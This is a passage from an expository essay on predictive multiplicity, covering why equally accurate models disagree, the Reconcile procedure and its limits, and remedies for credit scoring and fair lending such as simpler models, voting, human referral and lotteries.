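Equally accurate models can also disagree because of noise that no model could predict. If half of the applicants with identical inputs default, predicting default and predicting repayment are equally accurate, so two models can differ about these applicants without either having missed any information in the inputs. In the simulations, the ambiguity rate rose from 1 to 21 per cent as the two outcomes overlapped more. Ganesh and colleagues therefore advise that where noise is the main problem, a measure of uncertainty is enough and comparing many models adds little.

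Noise does not explain estimates as far apart as 9.3 and 40 per cent, though. Among 500 similar people, about 47 would default if the first estimate were right and 200 if the second were, so their records would show which was closer. But many people have few others like them in the data. Of the people in the seven datasets who shared their exact inputs with more than 20 others, fewer than 10 per cent were ambiguous. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from having too few records of unusual people, which more data might fix.

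### Random seeds and unfamiliar conditions

Models that score equally well on test data can also perform differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

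They found the same thing with ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients, which differed only in some of their starting weights. The models' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

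D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the better-known problem of models learning misleading clues from their training data. A skin-cancer model, for example, may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. If that were the only problem, identically trained models should fail in the same way. Here the training data were compatible with both good and bad ways of classifying a picture, and the seed influenced which one a model learned. Random noise in the labels is not a good explanation either, since people have little difficulty with many of the altered pictures.

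A seed usually controls several random elements at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each element, varying only that element, and another 100 varying all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes on five tasks, including spoken letters, handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and used tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

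On the three tasks without photographs or clothing images, networks with different starting weights usually formed the smallest Rashomon sets but disagreed the most. Their accuracies were more spread out, so fewer of them came within the tolerance of the best one. Changing the order of the data or the dropout pattern gave larger sets whose members mostly agreed. Varying all three gave results close to those for starting weights alone. Counting near-best models is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people the choice of model affects.

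Disagreement depended heavily on the task. For the colour photographs, where the networks were about 86 per cent accurate, the ambiguity rate reached roughly 50 per cent. Two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most 28 per cent of pictures, so different networks must have changed the predictions for different pictures. The rate also levelled off at moderate tolerances, so the exact choice of tolerance matters less there. For pictures of clothing, where accuracy was around 93 per cent, the ambiguity rate was mostly below 20 per cent. Even networks that gave the same answer could differ in which parts of the input appeared to matter most, and on the tasks without images these differences were also largest when the starting weights varied.

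### Which disagreements shrink with more data

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes. If model A's true risk is half a percentage point lower than model B's, 1,000 test cases are too few to show the difference, but with 100,000 it would be about four standard errors.

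According to Parikh, this kind of multiplicity disappears with unlimited data. That is true only if the tolerance shrinks as the data grow. If a bank keeps accepting any model within one point of the best, it will always accept B. With more data, the bank can learn that A is better, but the two models will still disagree. If the bank uses its tolerance only to allow for sampling error, it can lower the tolerance as records accumulate, and B will drop out of the set of accepted models.

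Structural causes persist however much data of the same kind the bank collects. One is missing information. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the bank lends to 6,000, of whom 1,200 default. It never learns whether the other 4,000 would have repaid. The default rate for all applicants could be anything from 12 per cent, if all 4,000 would have repaid, to 52 per cent, if none would. Ten times as many records of this sort would leave that range unchanged. Economists call this partial identification, and Parikh treats it as a Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero, since every value in the range fits the records equally well. To narrow the range, the bank needs different data, such as results from lending to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, or an assumption that its records cannot test.

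The eye-disease models had a similar problem, because more pictures from the four familiar cameras may not show how a model should read pictures from a fifth. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the related point that such cases call for extra information about the task. For example, training on rotated pictures may help a model recognise flowers, which look much the same at any angle, but may not help with traffic signs.

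The other structural cause is a loss function with several low points, which neural networks usually have. Some of these low points differ only in the order of the network's units. Five interchangeable units in a layer, for example, can be arranged in 120 orders, which changes the weights in each position but not the predictions. Other low points correspond to models that treat people differently.

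Procedural causes come from how developers search for a model and the limits they set. For instance, Singh and Castillo limited each of their ten initial searches to four hours, and none produced a model that the software could certify as the best. Two searches may return different models because both ran out of time. Faster computers or better algorithms could reduce this disagreement, but more prison records would not. Developers can also create near-ties by restricting the model class, as in Breiman's example of a regression limited to five of 30 variables. If the restriction excludes the true pattern, many of the permitted models may be about equally far from it.

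Parikh admits that it is hard to attribute a particular disagreement to one cause. For example, changing the seed leads to a different network partly because the loss has several low points and partly because the training method depends on where it starts. Parikh's paper brings together other people's results and does not measure how much each cause contributes. There is some direct evidence that more data helps. Apicella and colleagues cite work by Poiret and colleagues in which the explanations from near-best models became more stable as the training data grew. The census-income experiment cannot add to this evidence because it changed the period as well as the amount of data.

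### Do larger models agree more?

Developers of the most capable systems increase data, computing power and model size together, and disagreement seems to fall as they do. D'Amour and colleagues compared their standard image classifier with a larger one that was first trained on some 300 million pictures. They used ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

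| | Standard classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 50.9% | 25.3% |

On ImageNet, the error rate fell by about two fifths and disagreement by three fifths, so the larger models made fewer errors and had a larger proportion of them in common. But all 30 larger models started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the final stage of training. Thirty networks trained separately from scratch would probably have disagreed more.

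Even if models converge on similar internal representations as they grow, they may still give different answers. These 30 models began with the same representations and still disagreed, on average, about a quarter of the ObjectNet photographs. Parikh describes work in which Feng and colleagues deliberately trained networks to reason in different ways. The early layers of these networks remained similar, while the later ones grew increasingly different.

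D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT, which has 340 million parameters, and adapted each copy 20 times to particular tasks. The random seeds used at both stages affected how much the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes. BERT is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, so this experiment is weak evidence of how much two training runs of one of those models would differ.

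The evidence is better for different language models, which often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines results for 349 models on one collection of tests and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Some of this agreement is clearly due to models being related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on the other, agreed on 97 per cent of the questions both had missed. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent.

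Such agreement reduces ambiguity without improving the predictions. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that several models may agree and all be wrong. They are concerned with systems that send doubtful cases to a human expert. If such a system uses disagreement to identify doubtful cases, it will miss mistakes that all the models share.

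Models can share many of their mistakes and still differ enough for the choice between them to matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong ones at random, two of them would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on 7.9 per cent of the questions the best model was wrong and another was right.

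## Whether disagreement between good models can be resolved with data

Developers can look for mistakes where models disagree. If two language models give different answers to a question about Colombian law, for example, one may be right and the other wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) develops this idea into the strongest technical answer to critics of the idea of a single best model. It argues that when two equally accurate models differ substantially about enough people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it.

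In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a similar result for two people who start from the same prior probabilities. They cannot "agree to disagree" once each knows the other's conclusion and knows that the other knows theirs. Roth and colleagues assume only that both sides accept the same data, not that they share a prior.

### The Reconcile procedure

Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models that report probabilities and a set of fresh records that played no part in training either one. The developer chooses two numbers. Estimates more than ε apart count as a disagreement, and α is the share of people at which disagreement becomes too common to accept. For two models A and B that predict loan default, the steps are:

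1. Find everyone for whom the two estimates differ by more than ε. Stop if these people are less than a share α of the total.
2. Split them into those for whom A gives the higher estimate and those for whom B does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average estimate with the share of people who defaulted.
4. Pick the model and group with the largest error, taking into account both the size of the gap and the size of the group. Shift that model's estimates for everyone in the group by the gap.
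5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected model.

Suppose B's estimates are higher than A's for a group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants. On average, A predicts 0.30 and B predicts 0.50 for the group, and 45 per cent of its members default. A's average is 0.15 too low and B's is 0.05 too high, so the bank adds 0.15 to A's estimate for each person in the group.

This correction is certain to reduce A's squared error on these records. Let *f* be A's estimate for a person, *y* the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and Δ the correction. The average of *y* − *f* in the group is Δ by definition, so the average fall in squared error is

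E[(*f* − *y*)² − (*f* + Δ − *y*)²] = 2Δ · E[*y* − *f*] − Δ² = Δ²

With Δ = 0.15, A's squared error falls by 0.0225 within the group. The group is a tenth of all applicants, so the overall fall is 0.00225.

Reconcile can also break the tie between the bank's original yes-or-no models, which were each correct on 80 of the 160 applicants they disagreed on. Suppose A refused 100 of those applicants and B refused the other 60, and that 30 of the 100 and 10 of the 60 would default. A is then correct on the 30 defaulters it refused and the 50 repayers it approved, and B on 10 defaulters and 70 repayers. If "default" counts as a probability of 1 and "repay" as 0, four corrections bring both models to a risk of 30 per cent for the 100 and about 17 per cent for the 60. Under equal penalties for the two kinds of mistake, the bank approves all 160 and makes 40 mistakes instead of 80. Under its own penalties,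 which set the cut-off at 20 per cent, it refuses the 100 and approves the 60.

The bank had no reason to prefer either model on accuracy, but it could use the records to improve both. The groups are small, though. With 10 defaults among 60 people, the standard error of the default rate is about 5 percentage points, so the bank can't be confident that the true rate is below 20 per cent.

### Why it stops, and how much data it needs

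If the models differ about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups contains at least α/2. The models' averages in that group are more than ε apart, so the observed rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting the largest error therefore lowers a model's squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Reconcile rounds its corrections, which reduces the guaranteed fall to αε²/16. Squared error can't go below zero, so the number of corrections *T* has a limit:

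*T* ≤ (*B*₁ + *B*₂) · 16/(αε²)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' initial squared errors. If 20 per cent of applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 20 per cent risk has a squared error of 0.16. Two models with that error would need at most 2,560 corrections when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.2.

This argument covers the records at hand, but the full version of *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) extends the guarantee to new people, provided that they and the fresh records come from the same distribution. This requires on the order of ln(1/δ)/(α³ε²) records, ignoring some logarithmic factors, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. This number does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many inputs they use.

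Roth and colleagues call this "a remarkably small amount of data", but the constants are large. If α, ε and δ are all 0.05, the explicit error term in their theorem requires about a billion records to guarantee that the models disagree about less than 10 per cent of new people. The number is so high because the proof has to cover every pair of models that Reconcile could produce.

A bank with 10,000 fresh records can use a simpler check by running Reconcile on half of them and testing the results on the other half. Measuring disagreement doesn't require outcomes, so the bank could also do that on new loan applications. If the corrected models disagree on about 4 per cent of 5,000 applicants, the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points.

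### Tests on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile on five datasets, including the COMPAS records and German credit data. They paired models of different types trained on the same data, models of the same type trained on separate sets of people, and models of the same type trained on separate sets of inputs. The two models in each pair had squared errors within 0.05 of each other, but their estimates differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 per cent of people.

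Reconcile finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement on the test data fell to zero in nearly every case, and squared error generally fell too.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were lenient. Some pairs of models were not close to a tie, because a gap of 0.05 in squared error is large when a model that gives everyone the same risk may score 0.16. "Zero disagreement" also means only that no two estimates were more than 0.2 apart, so estimates of 10 and 29 per cent for the same applicant would count as agreement.

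Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, used a stricter standard and more models. For each of four datasets, they kept the 25 models with the lowest squared error on validation data, and counted two estimates as disagreeing if they were more than 0.05 apart. Their version of Reconcile starts with the pairs of models that disagree most. It moves the worse model's predictions partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if squared error falls on the disputed validation cases. The table shows percentage changes on test data, averaged over ten runs. Changes in accuracy are relative to averaging the 25 original models' predictions.

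| Prediction task | Records | Disagreement between pairs | Average gap between highest and lowest estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 32,561 | −99.7% | −84.6% | +0.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 6,172 | −99.8% | −89.6% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | 34,491 | −90.5% | −69.7% | +1.0% |
| Commuting time | 88,071 | −96.1% | −76.9% | +2.6% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Its gains in accuracy are smaller when measured against the best single model, which also beat the average by about 2.6 per cent on commuting time. Reconciliation was more accurate than the best single model only for moving house. The agreement also doesn't come entirely from data, because each correction gave the models' own average as much weight as the outcomes.

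Haghighat and colleagues tried two other methods. One, local patching, finds the validation cases most similar to a new person and shifts a model's estimate for that person if its errors on those cases are mostly in the same direction. On its own, local patching reduced disagreement by only 19 to 40 per cent and lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 4.2 per cent in the worst case. The researchers used five similar cases for each person and suspect that was too few.

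Outlier correction changes the labels of training cases that the good models consistently get wrong, and then retrains the models. This is risky for something as unpredictable as loan default. If a group of borrowers has a 5 per cent risk, one in twenty will default, and a bank that relabels those defaults as mistakes will underestimate its losses. The method also did not reliably reduce disagreement by itself.

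### Agreement short of the truth

The result of Reconcile can depend on which models the bank starts with, as the artificial example of four scorecards shows. Borrowers defaulted if they were under 30 or self-employed, but not both, and each card misclassified a different quarter of the 100 borrowers.

Card 1 wrongly predicts default for borrowers with both traits, and Card 4 does so for borrowers with neither. Reconciling these two cards corrects both mistakes and makes both cards right about everyone. Cards 1 and 2 are just as accurate at the start, but they disagree about all 50 self-employed borrowers. Half of those borrowers defaulted, so both cards move to a risk of 50 per cent and the procedure stops. Yet the records show that every self-employed borrower under 30 repaid and every older one defaulted. Reconcile doesn't test the two age groups separately because each card makes the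 same prediction for both.

Similar but milder effects occur in real data. Behzad and colleagues also merged collections of models by reconciling them one after another. On the income data, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the COMPAS records, the order could change measures of the remaining disagreement by more than 0.1.

Roth and colleagues accept the point, under the heading "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". They imagine one world where the chance of rain is one half every day, and another where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of rain. But if a forecaster predicted the rain better than chance, anyone who believed the chance was always one half would have to abandon that belief. Similarly, a bank that has reconciled Cards 1 and 2 can bring in Card 3 and then Card 4, and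 further corrections will make its predictions perfect.

They also propose "contestable models" to keep this process open. The developer attaches a fixed set of records to a model, and anyone can challenge the model by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the model's average estimate for it is clearly wrong when compared with the records, the model changes. Adding random noise to these comparisons makes it safe to reuse the records for a very large number of challenges. But the guarantee again requires a lot of data. The formula for reconciling models gives about 125 million records for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, even without its constants and logarithmic factors.

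Contestability is a good answer to the objection that the starting models fix the outcome permanently, since any two results can themselves be reconciled. But an applicant who needs a loan today still gets an estimate that depends on which models the bank has compared so far.

### People in small groups

Reconcile can leave the two models disagreeing about up to a share α of people, who need not be spread evenly across groups. If α is 5 per cent, the models could still disagree about every member of a group that makes up 3 per cent of applicants. Roth and colleagues prove that, after reconciliation, the models' average estimates for a group that is a share μ of the population differ by at most α/μ + ε. If α and ε are both 0.05, this limit is 0.15 for a group that is half the population but 0.55 for one that is a tenth of it, which gives the smaller group almost no protection.

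Lowering α helps only if there are enough records to measure the default rate in smaller groups. The disagreements that remain after Reconcile are therefore likely to affect people with unusual profiles, for whom records are scarce.

Behzad and colleagues argue that reconciliation can nevertheless help minorities. If one model predicts well for a minority and the other does not, reconciling them should make the second predict well too. They prove this for groups whose share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α). At the settings in their experiments, that threshold is about 97 per cent, so the theorem does not apply to any minority.

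Their experiment is better evidence. They gave one model random predictions for the second-largest racial group in each dataset. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as the other one. But random predictions are an easy fault to detect, and these groups were large enough for it to show up in the data.

### The same probability, a different decision

A bank with a cut-off of 20 per cent will approve an applicant whose estimated risk is 19 per cent and refuse one whose estimated risk is 21 per cent. If two models give the same person these two estimates, they agree under any reasonable choice of ε but lead to opposite decisions.

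Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) show in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that Reconcile can even make decisions worse. In their example, with figures filled in, a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of patient and treats anyone whose estimated risk of illness is above 50 per cent.

| | Truly ill | First model, before | First model, after | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
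| First kind of patient | none | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Second kind of patient | all | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The second model's prediction is higher for every patient, so all the patients are in one group. Half of them are ill, which matches the second model's average prediction of 50 per cent. The first model's average is 30 per cent, so Reconcile adds 20 points to each of its predictions. Its squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the models now agree exactly. But a hospital using the first model used to leave the healthy patients untreated, which was correct. Now it treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

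Such bad models are unlikely in practice, since predicting a 50 per cent risk for everyone would give a squared error of only 0.25. Still, the example proves that a lower squared error does not ensure better decisions. Decisions can get worse because Reconcile shifts the predictions for everyone in a group by the same amount, which can push some of them across a cut-off in the wrong direction.

Du and colleagues propose an algorithm called ReDCal, which also corrects the models on groups defined by the action each model recommends. In their experiments, it reduced the losses from decisions and led the two models to recommend the same action for almost everyone. The developer has to list the possible actions and their losses in advance, so a hospital, for example, must first decide how much worse it is to miss an illness than to treat a healthy person.

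### Which records and which inputs

Höltgen and Williamson make two objections to this approach, and the one about fixed inputs is easier to answer than the one about repeated draws from a distribution. Reconcile works on the models' predictions, so one model can use income while the other uses payment history, as long as the bank has both kinds of data for the same people. Behzad and colleagues reconciled pairs of this type.

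In reply to a similar worry, Roth and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the inputs omit something important about a person should add it. They say their method would need no more data even if the record included the position of every molecule in the person's body. That is true of the theorem, but adding inputs helps only with facts that someone can record. Even then, if neither model uses the added fact, Reconcile may never form a group in which it matters, as with age in Cards 1 and 2.

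The objection about the distribution is more serious. The results assume two parties "who agree on the data distribution", and in lending the parties may not agree on it. Roth and colleagues say their results do not require the world to be random, since every true "probability" could be 0 or 1. The algebra behind each correction also works for any finite list of people.

Suppose the default rate in the disputed group was 45 per cent last year but 35 per cent over the past four years. If the bank uses last year's records, it raises A's estimates from 0.30 to 0.45. If it uses all four years, A is off by 0.05 and B by 0.15, so it lowers B's estimates from 0.50 to 0.35. The choice of period determines which model the data seem to refute. Later outcomes may show which period was the better guide, but the bank has to choose one before it can run the procedure.

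### What reconciliation leaves open

Roth and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity to searching within a restricted model class, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. A corrected model need not belong to its original class, which is how Cards 1 and 4 could end up correct for everyone.

This freedom is a drawback for anyone who, like Hoadley, wants a small scorecard. After reconciliation, the bank would have to run two scorecards to find out which corrections apply to an applicant, and the result would be harder to check by hand. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one simple model to imitate the reconciled predictions. But if several simple models imitate them equally well, the bank again has to choose among them.

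Within these limits, Reconcile works well for disagreements that come from random seeds, training methods or narrow model classes, if they affect many people whose outcomes are known. It also handles noise sensibly. When two yes-or-no models disagree about applicants whose behaviour nobody can predict, it replaces their definite answers with a shared estimate of the risk.

Data cannot resolve a disagreement between models where outcomes are missing. If two models disagree about the 4,000 applicants the bank refused, there is no default rate to check either model against. Data also cannot determine which outcome the models should predict. One model may predict whether a borrower will go 60 days without paying and another whether the borrower will go 90, and both may be right about the same borrower.

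Agreement on every defendant's risk would resolve little of the dispute over COMPAS. Two courts could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether to equalise precision or false-positive rates between black and white defendants.

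## What to do when several models are equally good

Even after a bank reconciles its models, it may have several left that perform about equally well on its data. The usual practice is to deploy the highest-scoring model without mentioning the others. Researchers have proposed several alternatives. The bank could choose among the good models on stated grounds, combine them, refer doubtful cases to a person, draw lots, or disclose how far the models disagree. These proposals rest on different assumptions about why the models disagree, and some conflict with others.

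### Choosing a simpler model

Hoadley kept his 27-characteristic scorecard because larger ones did no better on the test sample. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recommends, as a general policy, that developers compute the whole Rashomon set for a class of simple models, such as small decision trees or scorecards, and let people who know the subject choose from it. A program called TreeFARMS computes the set for decision trees, and a companion tool displays the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS records. If a loan officer objects that a tree lowers the predicted risk as debt rises, the bank can look for another tree in the set without training a new one.

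The policy works only if an accurate simple model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, explain why one often does. Picture models as points in a space, with similar models close together, and suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the region of near-best models contains a ball of radius δ, the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies inside the ball, so it is near-best too. A region that contains ten separate balls has at least ten such models. Measuring the region is usually impractical, so Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of very different learning methods. If several score about the same, the region may well be large, and a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

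Rudin and colleagues' main example is a set of loan records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The organisers thought no model of these records could be both accurate and easy to understand. On test data, boosted trees were 72.3 per cent accurate, an eight-layer neural network 72.2 per cent and logistic regression 73.1 per cent. A single decision tree with seven end points, which took 8.1 seconds to find, reached about 72 per cent.

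These models relied on different facts about the applicants. Scrambling an outside estimate of each applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent and logistic regression's by only 2 per cent. Scrambling the measure of revolving debt raised the boosted trees' loss by 3 per cent and logistic regression's by 23 per cent. A short tree therefore shows an applicant exactly how the bank decided, but not why people default.

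Rudin and colleagues attribute large Rashomon sets mainly to noisy outcomes, and they concede that the set can be tiny when the labels follow a complicated rule without noise. They would make understandable models the default for high-stakes decisions, with exceptions for tasks such as outlining an organ in a scan, where nobody needs an explanation. Finding the whole set takes much more computing than finding one model, though it usually takes only minutes for small trees and scorecards. A preference for simple models still leaves someone to choose among them, since all 1,365 COMPAS trees are simple.

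### Choosing a model that does less harm to a group

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) proposes that developers write a "meta-rule", a set of requirements for a model that go beyond accuracy. A lender's meta-rule might require over 95 per cent accuracy, inputs drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true-positive rates across groups. The developers would record their reasons for each requirement and the limits on their time and money, so that an outsider could judge whether they had searched hard enough.

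Such a search can succeed because changing some predictions barely reduces accuracy. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, a model should predict repayment for an applicant with a 48 per cent chance of default. Predicting default instead raises the chance of an error from 48 to 52 per cent. If a tenth of all applicants have this risk, the bank can reverse all their predictions and lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that two models with similar accuracy can differ most when many cases lie near the cut-off.

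Höltgen and Oliver then test a simple change, leaving a protected attribute such as sex or race out of the inputs. Many researchers think this achieves little, because other inputs can reveal the attribute, and that it makes predictions worse for everyone. Höltgen and Oliver point out that the curve logistic regression uses to turn a weighted total into a probability is S-shaped and steepest at 50 per cent. Including sex shifts every woman's total by the same amount. A shift that lowers a probability from 95 to 90 per cent also lowers one from 68 to 50, so an adjustment that is right on average can push many women below the cut-off.

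Höltgen and Oliver measured disparate impact as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees with and without the attribute, on two sets of US census records and on Swiss data about job seekers. Leaving the attribute out cut disparate impact by 15 to 80 per cent. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1 per cent, and it sometimes rose. The census datasets contain between 1.4 and 3.2 million records, so the result can hardly be due to small samples.

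They also imitated the Austrian AMS system with the Swiss data. Boosted trees that used gender put 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men in group C, which had no access to costly training. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 per cent, and a standard measure of how well the model ranks people fell from 0.700 to 0.697. The gap narrowed partly because the model put more men in group C, which left those men worse off.

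This is good evidence that a habitual choice of inputs can create an avoidable gap. But, as Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge, it doesn't show that omitting the attribute is a general remedy. They did not compare omission with methods that target the gap directly, such as changing the cut-offs, and they warn that some medical models should keep the attribute. A dosing model for zolpidem that ignored sex would repeat the original mistake. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, with methods for sampling a Rashomon set and finding its fairest members.

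### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that American lenders might have a legal duty to look for less discriminatory models that perform equally well. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to consider race or sex. The official commentary on it also covered practices that seem neutral but harm a protected group more than others. A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless it could reasonably meet that need by means "less disparate in their impact". Lawyers call such means a less discriminatory alternative. If two models predict default equally well and one refuses fewer black applicants, a lender that uses the other takes a legal risk.

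By late 2026 most of the federal pressure had gone. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, in line with other agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the credit act. Two civil-society groups sued over this on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* confirms that the change faces more than one challenge.

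Some states are moving the other way. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill to step up the state's own enforcement. Federal agencies also cannot repeal a statute by declining to enforce it, and less discriminatory alternatives remain central to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A lender that doesn't search for such alternatives in 2026 therefore has little to fear from federal regulators, but the courts and the states could still act against it.

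### Voting and averaging

A bank can let several models vote instead of choosing one. Black and colleagues recommend this for public authorities, which have a special duty to be consistent. Of all possible models, the majority vote of a set disagrees least, on average, with a randomly chosen member of that set. There is some evidence that combining models also helps with fairness. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Cooper and others, who averaged over many resamples of datasets common in fairness research and got models that were already fair. The unfairness that other researchers tried to correct may have come from the single model they happened to train.

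Taking a majority vote among models still requires somebody to choose the models. Suppose models A and B are each 80 per cent accurate and disagree about 160 of 1,000 applicants, and a third model, C, is added. C affects the result only where A and B disagree, so the vote gives the shared predictions of A and B for 840 applicants and C's predictions for the other 160.

Suppose C is right about 100 of the 160. The vote is then right about 720 + 100 applicants, which makes it 82 per cent accurate. But the bank could have added model D, which is also right about 100 of them, though not the same 100:

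| The 160 disputed applicants | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **C right** | 60 | 40 |
| **C wrong** | 40 | 20 |

Both committees are 82 per cent accurate, and they disagree about 80 people. Voting has improved on A and B and halved the disagreement, but the bank again has two equally good models and must pick one.

Larger committees give more consistent decisions. If 60 per cent of the models in a set would approve an applicant, a committee of 101 drawn at random approves her about 98 per cent of the time. If only 51 per cent would, it approves her about 58 per cent of the time, so the decision for people near an even split still depends on which models are drawn. The bank must also decide how to combine the models' estimates. Suppose the cut-off is 20 per cent and three models estimate her risk at 10, 15 and 45 per cent. The bank would approve her by two votes to one if it took a majority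 vote, but refuse her if it used the average, which is 23 per cent.

Combining models can also reduce accuracy. *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) found that a simple ensemble designed to treat people fairly across models may predict worse. The vote of 15 language models on Colombian law did worse than the best single model. By combining models, the bank also gives up the short scorecard that an applicant could check by hand.

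### Sending contested cases to a person

When A and B disagree, the bank can decline to predict and pass the file to a loan officer. It then automates 840 decisions and gets 720 of them right, or 86 per cent. The officer must be right about more than 80 of the remaining 160 to beat either model.

Referral makes sense if the officer can get information the models lack, for example by asking a self-employed applicant for recent invoices. It makes much less sense if the outcome is close to random, because the officer can't predict it well either. Referral also misses the 120 applicants whom both models misclassify, because nothing marks them as doubtful.

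Staff time limits how many files the bank can refer for human review. With two models, it refers 16 per cent. If it referred everyone whose prediction would change under some near-best model, it would refer 44 per cent of cases with a set of models like the one Marx and colleagues found for the COMPAS records. The bank would have to ignore disagreement from small minorities of models, and the threshold it chose would determine whose cases staff review.

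### Drawing lots

Black and colleagues distinguish random choices from arbitrary ones. Someone who chooses randomly has decided to leave the matter to chance and can say why, whereas someone who chooses arbitrarily may not know that there was a choice. They describe two ways for a developer to choose randomly. One is to draw a new model for every decision, which suits frequent, trivial decisions such as which advertisement to show. The other is to draw one model and apply it to everybody, which they prefer for lending and hiring.

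The argument for drawing lots concerns what happens when many institutions make decisions the same way. According to Black and colleagues, the philosophers Creel and Hellman hold that an arbitrary decision is a problem only if it shuts a person out everywhere, as when all lenders use the same model. Jain, Creel and Wilson likewise argue for randomness in allocating scarce goods, because one rule applied everywhere can exclude the same people each time.

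Suppose 70 per cent of the near-best models would reject a certain applicant, and she can apply to ten banks. If the banks all use one model drawn at random from the set, the chance that all ten reject her is 70 per cent. If each bank draws its own, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Little accuracy is lost, since no model in the set is worse than the best by more than the tolerance. But random selection doesn't help an applicant whom every near-best model rejects, and the calculation fails if the banks buy from one vendor or rely on the same credit score.

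Voting pulls in the opposite direction. Ten banks that adopt the same majority vote become perfectly consistent and refuse her ten times.

Black and colleagues argue that arbitrariness can be harmful even when another lender is available. They point out that US credit laws guard against careless decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. They also cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who discuss a study of 500,000 credit files. For 29 per cent of the consumers, the scores from the three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points. Citron and Pasquale see this as a sign of arbitrary assessment, but the spread also gives a consumer with one bad score a chance elsewhere.

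A lottery is easiest to defend when the supply of something is fixed and people have about equal claims to it, as with public housing for equally needy families. The case is weaker for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who seems likely to repay, and an applicant who gets a loan by luck and then defaults is worse off than without it.

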